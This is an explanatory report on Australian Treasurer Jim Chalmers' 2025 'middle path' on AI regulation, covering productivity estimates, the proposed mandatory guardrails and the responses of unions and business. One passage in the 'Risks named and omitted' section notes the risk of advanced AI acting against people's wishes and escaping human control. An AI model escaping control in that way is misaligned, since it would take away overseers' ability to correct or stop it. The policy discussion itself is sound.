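# Jim Chalmers' August 2025 case for a middle path on AI regulation

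## The debate over productivity and AI rules before August 2025

Jim Chalmers became Treasurer of Australia in May 2022, when Labor won government under Anthony Albanese, and kept the post after Labor's landslide in May 2025. In August 2025, in an op-ed and a series of interviews, he argued that Australia should take a "middle path" on artificial intelligence, between leaving the technology unchecked and trying to reverse its spread. By then the government had been consulting on AI rules for two years. It had proposed binding duties for risky uses of AI, replaced the minister who proposed them, and made productivity its main economic aim, but it had not decided whether the duties would become law.

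### Productivity and the roundtable

Productivity is how much an economy produces for each hour worked (labour productivity) or for each unit of labour and capital combined (multifactor productivity). Over long periods, it largely determines how fast wages can rise without prices rising too. In *Treasurer Jim Chalmers: Economic reform in our second term*, a speech to the National Press Club on 18 June 2025, Chalmers called productivity the government's "primary focus".

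Chalmers said productivity grew half as fast in the ten years before the pandemic as it had two decades earlier. In 2022 Treasury, the government's economics department, cut its long-run assumption for annual productivity growth by a fifth, to match the average of the previous twenty years. By June 2025 the twenty-year average was closer to 0.8 per cent. At that pace, an hour of work produces only about 8 per cent more after a decade. Two months later, in *Opening remarks, Economic Reform Roundtable day 2, Parliament House, Canberra*, Chalmers (2025) added that the 2010s were the weakest decade for productivity growth in 60 years.

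Some of these comparisons favoured Chalmers. He noted that Labor's 2022 win coincided with the largest quarterly fall in productivity growth in almost half a century, which placed the start of the problem before he took office, and he blamed the more recent slide partly on the end of a "COVID productivity bubble". But the long decline does not depend on his choice of dates, and he acknowledged that almost every comparable country shared it.

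Treasury gave the incoming government four explanations for weak productivity growth: too little dynamism and innovation, too little private investment, skills that were scarce or poorly matched to business needs, and an economy moving towards services, where gains are harder to find and measure. The shift to services helps explain the interest in AI, since much of the work AI can take over is office and service work.

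Albanese announced a meeting on these problems on 10 June 2025, with Chalmers as convenor. Albanese wanted it to lead to "concrete and tangible actions", as SBS reported in *Anthony Albanese announces new move to tackle Australia's productivity problem*. The meeting became the Economic Reform Roundtable, which ran in Canberra from 19 to 21 August. Treasury (2025) described its purpose as building consensus among business, unions, civil society, government and other experts on how to raise productivity, make the economy more resilient and make the budget sustainable.

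The roundtable was deliberately small, held in the Cabinet room, which has about 25 seats around its table. Chalmers asked participants to follow three rules. Their ideas had to serve the national interest rather than a sector's, cost the budget nothing overall, and be specific enough to act on. Ministers would then consider whatever was affordable and had enough support. Chalmers told the Press Club that if reform failed, it would be for lack of consensus, not for lack of ideas or courage. AI fell under data and digital technology, one of the five parts of the government's productivity agenda. Chalmers had asked the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic advisory body, for a report on each part, and he scheduled AI for the end of the roundtable's second day.

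### Who held the power to regulate

Tim Ayres, not Chalmers, was the minister in charge of AI regulation. Ayres, a senator and former official of the Australian Manufacturing Workers' Union, became Minister for Industry and Innovation in May 2025. He worked alongside Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology and the digital economy. Other ministers handled parts of the subject. For instance, the Attorney-General's Department led on copyright, and Amanda Rishworth was responsible for workplace relations.

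Chalmers had influence because he set the roundtable's agenda and commissioned the Productivity Commission's reports. In the week of the Press Club speech, he also won Cabinet's agreement to a bigger focus on productivity in the Expenditure Review Committee, which vets spending, and to a letter asking regulators across government for specific, measurable ways to reduce compliance costs. Ayres would have to take any new AI law to the colleagues who had just agreed to these measures. As the economic minister and the roundtable's convenor, Chalmers could shift the government's priorities when he talked about AI rules, but his remarks did not settle what the law would require.

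### The guardrails of September 2024

The proposal that Ayres inherited came from Ed Husic, Minister for Industry and Science in Labor's first term. In September 2024 his department published the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024). It set out ten duties, which the department called guardrails. An organisation with a high-risk AI system would have to:

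1. publish who is accountable for the system and how the organisation will comply;
2. find and reduce risks, including risks to communities and society;
3. secure the system, and check the quality and origin of its data;
4. test the system before release and monitor it afterwards;
5. make sure that a person can understand, oversee and override it;
6. tell people when AI informs a decision about them, when they are dealing with an AI, and when AI made the content they are looking at;
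7. give people a way to complain or to challenge a decision;
8. share information about risks with other firms in the supply chain;
9. keep records that outsiders can inspect;
10. carry out an assessment showing compliance before release, and repeat it periodically.

The duties would fall on developers, who design, build, train or adapt AI, and on deployers, who use or supply it to provide a product or service. End-users would have none. One of the department's examples of high-risk AI is software that scans job applicants' CVs. The developer would have to test the software and explain its limits to the employer. The employer would have to tell applicants about the software, handle their complaints and report serious failures to the developer.

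Whether an AI system counted as high risk depended mostly on its use. The department proposed that organisations consider possible harm to people's rights, health and safety, and legal position, to particular groups, and to society, as well as how severe and widespread the harm might be. Several of its examples came from the workplace. A rostering system that ignored an employee's caring duties could be high risk, as could software that monitored workers to judge their performance. A tool that filled in payroll forms from existing timesheets probably would not be.

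The department proposed treating general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, differently by covering all of them, because nobody can foresee all their uses. Most of the highly capable ones come from abroad, so many of the developers' duties would apply to foreign companies. Any organisation training a large state-of-the-art model with potentially dangerous capabilities would also have to disclose the training run to the Australian Government.

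The department left open how to put the duties into law, and offered three routes:

| Route | How it would work | The department's main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Amend existing laws one by one | Each regulator adds the guardrails to its own rules | Slow, and likely to make gaps and inconsistencies worse |
| Framework legislation | One law defines the guardrails, and other laws are amended to apply them | Consistent terms, but still limited by existing regulators' powers |
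| An AI Act | One law imposes the duties directly, with an independent regulator | May need a new regulator, and care to avoid duplicating existing rules |

Husic's argument for acting was partly economic. The department reasoned that low public trust was slowing businesses' adoption of AI, so rules that raised trust would speed it up. In *The Albanese Government acts to make AI safer*, Husic (2024) presented the proposal alongside an estimate that generative AI could add $45 billion to $115 billion a year to the economy by 2030. That estimate came from Microsoft and the Tech Council of Australia, an industry body, and both had an interest in a high figure. Husic and Chalmers both wanted more AI in the economy, and the dispute inside the government was over whether binding rules would help or hinder that.

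At the launch, reporters asked whether firms would face fines and whether the rules would start in 2025. Husic referred both questions to the consultation (*Press conference on AI guardrails policy*). The government released a voluntary safety standard the same day, which businesses could follow in the meantime. The consultation closed on 4 October 2024, and the government had published 275 submissions by mid-October (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis 2024, *Taking responsibility*).

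Husic left the ministry on 12 May 2025 with no bill before parliament. He kept arguing for an AI Act and called the existing rules a "Swiss cheese landscape", according to Smith's *Minister Tim Ayres says job fears shouldn’t hold Australia back*. Ayres told Smith in June that he would talk to colleagues before reaching a final view on regulation or legislation, though his instinct was "leaning into the opportunity". He also said he wanted a pragmatic course between AI's "boosters" and its "doomsayers", which is close to the position Chalmers would take in August. In The Guardian's *Australia has ‘no alternative’ but to embrace AI*, published on 12 June 2025, Ayres likewise promised to work on legislation and regulation while warning that the country needed to move quickly.

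### What Chalmers had already said

Chalmers was writing about machines and work before he became Treasurer. In 2017, as Labor's shadow finance minister, he published *Changing Jobs* with Mike Quigley, the former head of the company building Australia's national broadband network. In his August op-ed, *Australia shouldn't fear the AI revolution*, Chalmers (2025) recalled that the book grew out of a discussion circle he ran with Andrew Charlton. Eight years after the book came out, Charlton was one of the two ministers working with him on AI.

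*Changing Jobs*, by Chalmers and Quigley, asked which jobs would survive automation, which would disappear, and who would win and lose, according to a bookseller's review that found its analysis "tempered and sensible" (Saliba, 2017). Chalmers and Quigley argued that bursts of technology need not bring bursts of inequality, and that Australia could combine technological change with the "fair go", the national phrase for giving everyone a decent chance. On that view, automation will happen regardless, and policy determines who benefits from it.

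By early 2025 Chalmers was stressing growth. *Treasurer eyes AI and private sector to boost Australia’s productivity* (Garaca Djurdjevic, 2025) dates his speech to the Business Council of Australia, which lobbies for the country's largest companies, to the first week of February. Chalmers apparently gave it at the closed-door dinner with 30 chief executives that Curtis described in *Jim Chalmers has reassured big business leaders*. He spoke of the "huge gains on offer" from AI and "not just the guardrails", which InnovationAus took as a sign of shifting priorities in *‘Not just the guardrails’*. If this date is right, Chalmers had changed his emphasis three months before Husic lost the portfolio, so the reshuffle cannot fully explain the government's cooler tone on regulation.

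The line drew wider notice in June. In *Treasurer Jim Chalmers Backs Light-Touch AI Rules in Productivity Push*, published in the Australian Financial Review on 14 June, Read and Coorey (2025) wrote that Chalmers backed light-touch regulation and that the government was focused on productivity "rather than establishing guardrails". They judged his position closer to business's than to the unions'.

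Chalmers had actually told the newspaper, "We are overwhelmingly focused on capabilities and opportunities, not just guardrails," which leaves room for guardrails in a way that "rather than" does not. The journalist Michelle Grattan read the passage back to him in an interview four days later, where he made the same correction himself. He said regulation and capability were "not an either/or" and "obviously we need guardrails", according to Treasury's *Interview with Michelle Grattan, Politics podcast, The Conversation* (2025). He wanted to stress skills, data centres and the infrastructure behind AI, and he expected AI to be a "game-changer" for the economy.

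Reporters summarised his position as "light-touch", which reflected his emphasis better than his exact words. He had said that guardrails were necessary, but not which ones, or whether they included Husic's ten. Grattan also asked whether AI might resemble the tariff cuts of the Hawke and Keating governments in the 1980s and 1990s, which brought large gains but left many people worse off. Chalmers answered that AI would augment jobs and take over some of their duller tasks, and that unions had to be part of the conversation. He did not address the comparison or say what the government would do for people who lost their jobs, a central question of his book.

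### Business and unions by June 2025

Business and the unions already disagreed over how to regulate AI. In *Big Business Advocates for AI Productivity Amidst Union Concerns Over Job Losses*, Sakkal (2025) reported on 2 June that the Business Council wanted Australia to avoid broad laws like the European Union's, while Sally McManus, secretary of the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU), wanted federal rules to stop employers from imposing AI in ways that destroyed jobs or took workers' data. The council supported some regulation, and its own report called for clear, risk-based rules that encouraged innovation. The ACTU's demands went well beyond product safety. By mid-June it was seeking a right for workers to refuse to use AI that was not in the public interest, as the Australian Financial Review reported in *ACTU Advocates for Workers' Right to Refuse AI Use* (2025).

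Steven Kennedy, then the head of Treasury and soon to head the Prime Minister's department, shared business's view. According to Sakkal, he said in late May that the government should prefer existing regulations to new ones. Eight months earlier the industry department had concluded nearly the opposite, that the existing system was "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI.

Both the opposition and unions criticised ministers. In *Tim Ayres is wrong. Unions should not control AI use in workplaces*, the opposition senator Dave Sharma complained that Ayres's remarks about a role for unions amounted to "some sort of veto" over AI at work (Sharma, 2025). Later in June, Andrew Leigh, the assistant minister for productivity, took a light-touch position on AI. Business welcomed it, while unions warned of "dysfunction and inequality", as Karp (2025) reported in *Unions Criticize Andrew Leigh’s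 Assurances That Artificial Intelligence Won’t Eliminate Jobs*. Chalmers had meanwhile told Grattan that McManus would attend the August roundtable. Bran Black, the Business Council's chief executive, would also be there.

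## What Chalmers argued

Chalmers described three positions on AI and claimed the middle one. He first did so on 31 July 2025 on Channel 7's breakfast programme Sunrise, where he said one group wanted to "let it rip" and another wanted to "turn back the clock" and pretend the technology was not happening, according to Australian Treasury's *Interview with Natalie Barr and Matt Shirvington, Sunrise, Channel 7* (2025). The government, he said, would take "a responsible middle path". Over the next two weeks he repeated the contrast in an op-ed, a press conference and two longer interviews. He had first used it to describe attitudes to technology, but it became his answer to questions about law.

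### From attitudes to law

The op-ed ran in The Guardian. Treasury's website dates it 4 August, but The Indian Sun (2025) reported on it on Sunday 3 August, and Chalmers later said he wrote it "on the weekend". He now called his position a "responsible middle course" and added that Australia should regulate "as much as necessary" to protect Australians and "as little as possible" to encourage innovation.

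Late on 5 August, the Productivity Commission released its interim report on data and AI, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), which recommended amending existing laws where possible. At a press conference the next day, Chalmers called the commission's broad directions "largely consistent" with his own, according to Australian Treasury's *Press conference, Canberra* (2025). He contrasted "the let it rip crowd" with people who would pull the doona (a duvet) over their heads. When a reporter asked whether AI needed new regulation, he returned to the middle path: "You can overdo it and you can underdo it". That evening, in Australian Treasury's *Interview with Sarah Ferguson, 7.30, ABC* (2025), he presented the contrast and the rule as one position. By 13 August, when Michelle Grattan interviewed him again, he had widened the second half of the rule to say that light regulation would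 encourage "innovation and productivity, economic growth", according to Treasury.

Throughout, Chalmers rejected both reversing the technology and leaving it alone, and aimed to make Australians "beneficiaries, not victims" of AI. But he never named anyone who held either position, and Husic, the ACTU and the Business Council proposed neither. The contrast therefore did little to show where he stood among the people arguing with him.

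### Two ways AI could raise output

Chalmers began the op-ed with how much had changed since he co-wrote *Changing Jobs* in 2017. Canva, an Australian design-software company, had grown in value from US$1 billion to more than US$30 billion. People had taken up large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, seven times faster than they took up the internet. But businesses were still deciding what AI to "build, buy or borrow". He then described two ways AI would affect the whole economy.

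Chalmers argued that AI makes information cheaper to process. His example was eBay, whose translation tools increased cross-border sales as much as moving buyers and sellers 26 per cent closer together would have. This matters to Australia because it is far from its markets. He also cited a World Trade Organization forecast that AI could raise trade volumes by up to 13 per cent.

Cheaper analysis then speeds up problem-solving. Research costs less, and a shortage of specialists holds up fewer projects. Some projects that would have lost money become worth doing, so investment rises, and demand for human experts rises with it.

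The first effect has better support. The eBay figure describes a real change in trade, though from one company's tools. Chalmers gave no example or number for the second effect, but it could matter more in the long run because faster research could raise growth permanently. The Productivity Commission's final *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), published in December, cites AlphaFold, an AI program that takes minutes to predict protein structures that used to take researchers months or years to work out. The commission found such results promising, but was unsure how much AI would speed up science and even less sure how that would affect growth.

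### Why Chalmers expected more jobs to change than disappear

Chalmers relied on two studies of how people used AI at work. One found that in more than half of uses, workers went back and forth with the model, which added to their skills. The other found that models often automated part of a role and freed employees for more valuable work, without cutting their hours. He also said that more than half of today's jobs are in occupations that did not exist when the Second World War began. When a reporter asked on 6 August whether he was comfortable with AI causing job losses, he said that technological change "typically creates more opportunities than it discards", according to the Australian Treasury.

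The historical point covers about 80 years. Goldman Sachs cites a similar figure from the economist David Autor, that 60 per cent of workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940. The figure shows that new kinds of work appeared, but not whether the people who lost the old jobs got the new ones, or how long they waited. The studies of AI use describe what people did with the models of the time, but more capable models could take over whole tasks that those workers shared with a chatbot.

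Evidence published the day after the second Grattan interview partly supported him. Jobs and Skills Australia, the government's workforce adviser, estimated that generative AI could augment about 55 per cent of tasks and automate 13 per cent, according to the Australian Government's (2026) response to a parliamentary inquiry into digital workplaces. But the Productivity Commission reported that the adviser's modelling also showed AI causing job losses at first and supporting extra jobs later. Even on this fairly hopeful forecast, some workers would need help in the early years.

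Chalmers thought people in medium-skilled work had the most at stake. He wrote that some economists expected demand to rise for manual jobs that are hard to automate and for highly skilled jobs that use technology, but to fall for medium-skilled tasks. He also wrote that medium-skilled workers had "the most to gain", since AI might help them do more specialised and better-paid work. He accepted that unemployment could rise for a while if training fell behind. His remedy was education and skills, which he called a shared responsibility of government, business and unions. He did not mention income support for people whose jobs disappeared.

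In its 2026 response, the government also named women, First Nations people, older workers, people with disability and people in regional areas as at higher risk of disruption. Treasury warned that AI could disrupt high-skilled, non-routine work in a way no earlier technology had, according to Michael West Media's *Treasury tips AI as key driver of productivity growth*. If so, some of the highly skilled jobs that were expected to gain are also at risk.

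### How large the gain might be

Chalmers acknowledged that economists disagreed widely. He cited an estimate by the Nobel Prize-winning economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise productivity by 0.7 per cent over ten years, and wrote that some private-sector estimates, which he did not identify, were up to 30 times higher. Thirty times 0.7 per cent is 21 per cent. He also quoted a figure of 7 per cent from the bank Goldman Sachs, but it measures GDP, so the two are not directly comparable.

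Chalmers rounded Acemoglu's figure up slightly. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu put the increase in multifactor productivity at no more than 0.66 per cent, and argued that even this might be too high. GDP would rise by more, because firms also invest more when productivity improves. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives Acemoglu's estimate for GDP as 1.1 to 1.6 per cent over the decade.

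Chalmers' wording of the Goldman estimate could mislead. He wrote that AI could "drive GDP growth up 7 per cent", which sounds like an increase in the growth rate. The bank's economists, Hatzius, Briggs and Kodnani, wrote that AI could "eventually increase annual global GDP by 7%", meaning the world economy would end up 7 per cent larger than otherwise. They separately estimated that US labour productivity would grow almost 1.5 percentage points a year faster for ten years after businesses had widely adopted AI.

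Chalmers' op-ed came out before the commission released its own estimate. The table puts all of these on a yearly basis.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, *The simple macroeconomics of AI* | US multifactor productivity | At most 0.66% | 0.07% |
| Acemoglu, from MIT | US GDP | 1.1–1.6% | 0.11–0.16% |
| Productivity Commission | Australian multifactor productivity | Above 2.3% | 0.23% |
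| Productivity Commission | Australian labour productivity and GDP | About 4.3% | 0.42% |
| Hatzius and colleagues | Global GDP | 7% | 0.68% |
| Hatzius and colleagues | US labour productivity | About 15% | Just under 1.5% |

The Productivity Commission reached its figure by reworking Acemoglu's. Both multiplied the share of economic activity that AI affects by the average productivity gain in that share. Acemoglu assumed that AI could help with 20 per cent of tasks and that firms would find it profitable for 23 per cent of those, or 4.6 per cent of activity. An average gain of 11.5 per cent in that share, after an allowance for harder tasks, raises productivity across the economy by 0.53 per cent.

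The commission kept the 20 per cent but replaced the 23 per cent, which came from a study of image-recognition software at 2022 prices. Computing costs were falling fast, and most firms could buy a ready-made tool instead of building one. The commission assumed that AI would pay off for 50 per cent of the tasks that needed custom tools and 90 per cent of those that ready-made tools could handle, and took the midpoint, 70 per cent. Applied to the 20 per cent, this meant AI would affect 14 per cent of activity. The commission also raised the average gain to 16.4 per cent, because AI can save on equipment and office space as well as labour. Multiplying 14 per cent by 16.4 per cent gives 2.3 per cent.

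Most of the gap between the two estimates therefore comes from adoption. The commission puts the share of affected activity at three times Acemoglu's figure, but its gain per task is less than one and a half times his. Chalmers gave a similar explanation in the op-ed, writing that economists differ over how long businesses will take to build AI into their work.

The commission also put the gain at $116 billion. It divided 2.3 per cent by labour's share of national income, 0.53, to get a 4.3 per cent rise in GDP, which is about $116 billion in Australia's $2.67 trillion economy. That is how much larger a year's output would be at the end of the decade, or about $4,400 per person. The ten-year total would be more than five times as large if the gain built up evenly. The $116 billion is close to the top of the industry estimate that Husic used in 2024, $115 billion a year by 2030. The University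 of Sydney's *Could AI really boost Australia's economy by $115 billion a year?* (2025) called for careful scrutiny of that claim because the technology companies behind it had a commercial interest in Australia's rules. The commission has no such interest, and its estimate is for about 2035, not 2030.

Adding the commission's 0.42 points to Australia's recent average productivity growth of about 0.8 per cent a year gives roughly 1.2 per cent. MacroBusiness' *Labor glosses over productivity recession* (2026) reported that Australian Treasury's forty-year outlook, the *Intergenerational Report 2026* (2026), assumes the same rate, and considered even that too optimistic. Bill Browne argued in The New Daily's *Govt is hyping artificial intelligence, but its figures tell another story* (2026) that the gains in the official figures would be enough to "roughly maintain the status quo". On these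 numbers he is right. A gain of that size would be well worth having, but it falls far short of Chalmers' prediction that AI will "completely transform our economy", which would need something closer to Goldman's estimate for American productivity.

The commission stressed the uncertainty. Other studies it reviewed ranged from 0.5 to 13 per cent, and it thought larger gains were possible in the long term. A more basic limit for the argument over rules is that its calculation does not include regulation. The $116 billion is an estimate of what AI might add, and it cannot be used to work out how much an AI Act would reduce that gain, or whether rules that raised public trust would increase it.

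### "As much as necessary"

After stating his rule, Chalmers listed work already under way. It included an investment in PsiQuantum, a quantum-computing company, centres to help businesses adopt AI, and the voluntary safety standard of 2024. He then named five areas for the government's next steps:

- building confidence in AI, to speed up its development and adoption;
- training and retraining workers;
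- attracting and coordinating investment in data infrastructure;
- promoting fair competition in global markets, and building demand and capability in Australia;
- using AI to deliver safe and better public services.

None of these imposes a legal duty on anyone who builds or uses AI. The first comes closest, because Husic had argued that binding rules would build confidence, but a business wary of new rules could just as easily read it as a promise to avoid them.

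The rule itself has the same problem. One example in the 2024 guardrails proposal was software that scans job applicants' CVs. Husic could cite Chalmers' rule to argue that testing the software before release and telling applicants about it are necessary to protect people. An employer could cite the same rule to reply that discrimination law already forbids biased hiring, so extra duties would go beyond what is necessary. To choose between them, a minister would have to settle three questions that Chalmers left open: how much harm justifies a new duty, which law should contain it and which regulator should enforce it.

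The Productivity Commission proposed a test for deciding when AI needs new rules. For each use of AI, the government would ask what extra risk it creates and whether existing rules, perhaps with better guidance and enforcement, cover that risk. If they do not, it would amend them. A law aimed specifically at AI would be justified only if existing rules could not be adapted well enough, and if rules that apply to any technology were impractical or inadequate. The commission put Husic's guardrails and the European Union's AI Act in this last-resort category. The test favours the status quo, because anyone who wants a new law has to show that everything else falls short, but it does give ministers specific criteria to apply.

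Chalmers welcomed the commission's direction but did not commit to the gap analysis in its interim report. When a reporter asked on 6 August whether he would, he replied that he was "not in the business of ticking and flicking specific recommendations", according to the Australian Treasury. He had reasons to hold back. The report was a draft, the roundtable was two weeks away, and AI law was Ayres's responsibility, as Chalmers reminded Grattan. He was nonetheless willing to take a firm position on copyright before the roundtable, ruling out weaker protection.

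Chalmers also said on 7.30 that whether the government used one act or several was "not the most important thing", according to Australian Treasury. He said what mattered was the nature of the regulation. The same duty can sit in one law or several, but the industry department had pointed out in 2024 that the choice of law affects how soon a duty starts and whether regulators can enforce it.

### Risks named and omitted

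In the op-ed, Chalmers named several risks beyond the labour market. He wrote that AI makes false information easier to create and spread, which exposes people to fraud and threatens democracies. It also makes surveillance cheaper and more effective, which reduces privacy and workers' autonomy. He also mentioned inequality, bias in algorithms, legal responsibility for decisions made with AI, and the energy, land and water that AI needs. He covered most of these risks in a sentence or less, without proposing a remedy.

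He then wrote that Australia was "well placed to manage the risks" and cited a 2020 ranking that put the country sixth in the world for AI companies and research institutions relative to the size of its economy. The ranking is evidence of a strong industry, but it is little evidence of whether Australia can prevent fraud or unfair surveillance.

Chalmers did not discuss loss of control, the possibility that advanced AI systems could act against people's wishes in ways that people cannot stop. He also did not mention AI's use in cyberattacks or weapons. Three days earlier, the Sunrise hosts had asked him about the "godfather of AI", who had resigned from Google to warn about the technology's dangers. They did not name Geoffrey Hinton, but the description refers to him. Hinton has warned that AI could become more intelligent than people and escape their control. Natalie Barr asked whether Australia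 had safeguards against "the bad parts of AI". Chalmers said he was confident of managing the risks but that "it won't be easy", according to the Australian Treasury. The only specific risk he named was to the labour market, though he acknowledged others "more broadly".

A breakfast interview leaves little time for detail, and a Treasurer will naturally talk about the economy. But the government had considered more extreme risks in its 2024 proposal, where it singled out large models with potentially dangerous capabilities.

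The omission also makes existing law look more complete than it is. Ministers could strengthen the laws and regulators that already deal with fraud, privacy, discrimination and workplace safety, but none of these obviously covers loss of control. In September 2026 Chalmers came closer to the subject in the Australian Financial Review's *Australia can be big winner from AI revolution* (2026), where he wrote that AI "has the potential to be self-developing", but he presented this as a reason to expect unusual economic effects.

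## How unions, business, politicians and commentators responded

By the time Chalmers published his op-ed, unions and employers were already disagreeing over how much control workers should have when a workplace adopts AI, Labor MPs over whether AI needed its own law, and technology companies and creators over copyright. Journalists asked Chalmers about all three disputes on 6 August, and he gave a clear answer only on copyright.

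### Workers' control over AI

The ACTU called for compulsory "AI Implementation Agreements" in *Unions seek enforceable agreements on the use of AI* (2025), published two days before Chalmers first spoke of a middle path. Employers would have to reach an agreement with their workforce before introducing new AI. Each agreement would include guarantees on job security, retraining, privacy, the use of workers' data and openness about the technology. Employers without one would lose access to government contracts and research and development incentives. The ACTU also wanted an AI Act and a National AI Authority to back the agreements.

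Joseph Mitchell, the ACTU's assistant secretary, argued that binding agreements would raise productivity as well as protect workers. He said that AI brings benefits when the people who use it help to introduce it, and that they will not embrace it if they fear for their jobs. He added that the agreements would protect employers who already consulted properly, because their competitors would have to do the same.

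Unions also doubted that workers would share in the gains without more bargaining power. The Media, Entertainment and Arts Alliance (MEAA), which represents journalists and performers, called the link between productivity and real wages "increasingly tenuous" in its *Submission to the Productivity Commission Interim Report* (2025). A Danish study cited in Davis, Sacher and Santow's *Submission to the Productivity Commission* (2025) gives this some support. It followed 25,000 employees in 7,000 workplaces over two years and found that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation. The same result supports Chalmers' view that AI had not cut people's hours. But the study concerns early chatbots and provides little evidence about systems that can finish a day's work on their own.

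The ACTU presented the agreements as a way to make employers consult. The workplace relations minister, Amanda Rishworth, later pointed out in an interview published by her department, DEWR, that employers already had a duty to consult under the Fair Work Act. The agreements would add a requirement for workers' consent, but the ACTU did not explain who would decide if talks failed. The funding penalty would make an agreement hard to refuse for a builder that depended on government contracts, but would have little effect on a retailer that received no government money.

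Innes Willox, chief executive of the Australian Industry Group (Ai Group), an employers' association, objected to the consent requirement. He said it "lets unions determine whether and in what ways Australian industry can adopt AI". He argued that employers should decide when to involve workers, because doing so would help in some cases and be unworkable in others. He also opposed using public money to reward businesses for striking deals with unions. That objection is serious because the government might have to turn down the best supplier over a matter unrelated to the contract. His remark that "you can't regulate a job into existence" is weaker, because the ACTU wanted to influence what happened to existing jobs, which workplace law already does.

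At the 6 August press conference, a reporter asked Chalmers whether his middle path included the agreements. He said the government listened to such ideas "just like we listen to the ideas of the Tech Council", according to the Australian Treasury. That evening on 7.30, Sarah Ferguson said the ACTU wanted an "effective veto" and asked whether the government could support one. Chalmers said "we need to be realistic about it" but that he would "always err on the side of workers having a say". When she pressed him, he said, "However you describe it, I think it's important that workers have a voice," according to the Australian Treasury.

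The difference between a voice and a veto matters only when workers object to a new system, because a veto would stop it and a voice might not. Chalmers did not say whether he wanted workers to be able to stop a system, though his call for realism suggested that he would not support a veto. Andrew Leigh, the assistant minister for productivity, was warmer on 3 September, praising unions for already bargaining over AI across industries (Treasury, 2025). But voluntary bargaining gives workers most influence where their union is already strong.

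### A separate law for AI

Ed Husic publicly backed an AI Act in the same week. In January, as minister, he had said the government was in "the final stages" of developing mandatory guardrails (Evans, 2025, *Productivity Commission says government must pause plan for 'mandatory guardrails' on AI*). Now on the backbench, he argued that AI needed economy-wide rules because it was likely to affect every part of the economy. Without a framework "up front", he said, the government would be left with a "Whac-A-Mole regulatory approach" (Sakkal, 2025, *Division in Albanese's Caucus as Government Moves to Halt AI Legislation*). The government's own consultation had also found existing laws inadequate for the risks of AI, as the Queensland University of Technology law academic Henry Fraser later noted.

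Senator Michelle Ananda-Rajah, who used AI to diagnose disease as a researcher before she entered parliament, told Sakkal that she was "trenchantly opposed" to Husic's model because she thought it would hold back a local AI industry before one existed. Other opponents argued that an Australian law could do little because no major AI company was based in the country. That objection is reasonable for rules on developers but much less persuasive for rules on deployers, since Australian law can readily apply to an Australian employer that uses foreign software to reject job applicants.

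The Productivity Commission's interim report gave Husic's opponents a more detailed case. The commission advised the government to pause work on the guardrails until it had reviewed the gaps in existing law and acted on the findings. The commission accepted that the guardrails described reasonable practice and noted that many large organisations already did something similar. But it objected to making them compulsory for every high-risk use, including those that other laws could handle. In 2024, for example, parliament responded to AI-made sexual images by banning people from sharing any sexual image, real or fake, without consent.

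Its best example was medical devices. The Therapeutic Goods Administration, which regulates them, had found close parallels to all ten guardrails in its existing rules. A company selling an AI diagnostic tool would therefore have to prove much the same things twice. But few products face rules as strict as those for medical devices. A company can sell software for scanning CVs without a regulator's approval, so the guardrails would add more protection in that case.

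The commission also argued that the prospect of heavy regulation was deterring investment. The Australian Information Industry Association had told it that businesses were taking a "wait-and-see" approach, and the accounting software company MYOB had asked for clarity about timing and legal responsibility. Both complaints were about uncertainty, which the government could have reduced by deciding either way. The commission replied that a new law might create more uncertainty until courts had tested it. It admitted it was hard to know how much investment Australia had lost.

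A pause could also last a long time. The commission named four public reviews of how federal rules applied to AI. Two had finished. The other two, including a review of consumer law by Chalmers' department, were incomplete or unpublished. The commission called for urgency but set no deadline.

Business groups were pleased. Willox said governments should regulate behaviour, "not technology", since misrepresenting a product is illegal whether the seller uses a fax machine or AI (O'Neill, 2025, *‘Tech bros get all the benefits’*). CPA Australia, an accounting body, agreed with the commission's caution but complained that it had offered small businesses no incentives or practical help to adopt AI (Cyber Daily, *Chalmers & Productivity Commission bullish on AI, but others not so sure*).

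In *PC Report proposes to sell out Australian workers and their industries* (2025), the ACTU accused the Productivity Commission of accepting the arguments of multinational technology companies "hook, line and sinker". Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, saw the influence of Donald Trump's deregulation, according to Information Age's *AI laws should be a last resort*. The Greens senator David Shoebridge called for an AI Act and an AI Safety Commission, and said Australia was becoming "AI's wild west" while Europe, Canada and Britain built proper laws. Europe is his only strong example, because Canada's bill had stalled before its 2025 election, as the Productivity Commission noted, and Britain had given its plans lower priority, according to Sakkal.

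The most developed independent response came from Davis and colleagues at the University of Technology Sydney's Human Technology Institute, who proposed what Chalmers' "middle course" should contain. They agreed with the commission that the government should look for gaps and prefer laws that apply to any technology. But they called a review of all Australian law a "Herculean task" and suggested a quick review covering the greatest risks while the government drafted the guardrails.

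The institute wanted to put the guardrails into framework legislation, one of three routes the industry department offered in 2024. One law would set standard definitions and a method for assessing risk, and sector-specific laws could depart from it where there was good reason. Developers and deployers would have to take reasonable steps to reduce risks. The law would also presume that whoever was responsible for a decision made with AI was liable for its effects, unless they could show otherwise.

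Davis and colleagues also criticised the commission for estimating the gains from AI but not the cost of its harms. They cited Robodebt, an automated scheme for recovering welfare payments. The government had expected it to save $1.7 billion over five years, but ended up paying $2.4 billion to the people affected. They suggested that AI might also add about $500 million a year to Australians' losses from scams. Neither figure can simply be subtracted from the commission's $116 billion, because Robodebt used a crude algorithm rather than AI, as they acknowledged, and the scam figure extrapolates from a four-month rise. But their examples show that governments can estimate harms in dollars, and that poorly controlled automation can cost more than it saves.

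Ted O'Brien, the opposition's treasury spokesman, attended the roundtable and called its AI sessions the "most beneficial" of the three days. Less than 24 hours after the roundtable ended, he told Capital Brief (*Ted O'Brien takes 'pro-technology' stance and queries Chalmers' 'middle course' on AI*) that nobody really understood expressions like "the middle way". He also warned that the government risked stifling AI by dwelling too much on its dangers.

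O'Brien was right that the phrase was vague, but his complaint about dangers is harder to support. Chalmers had listed risks in his op-ed, but none of his five proposed next steps would have placed a new legal duty on business.

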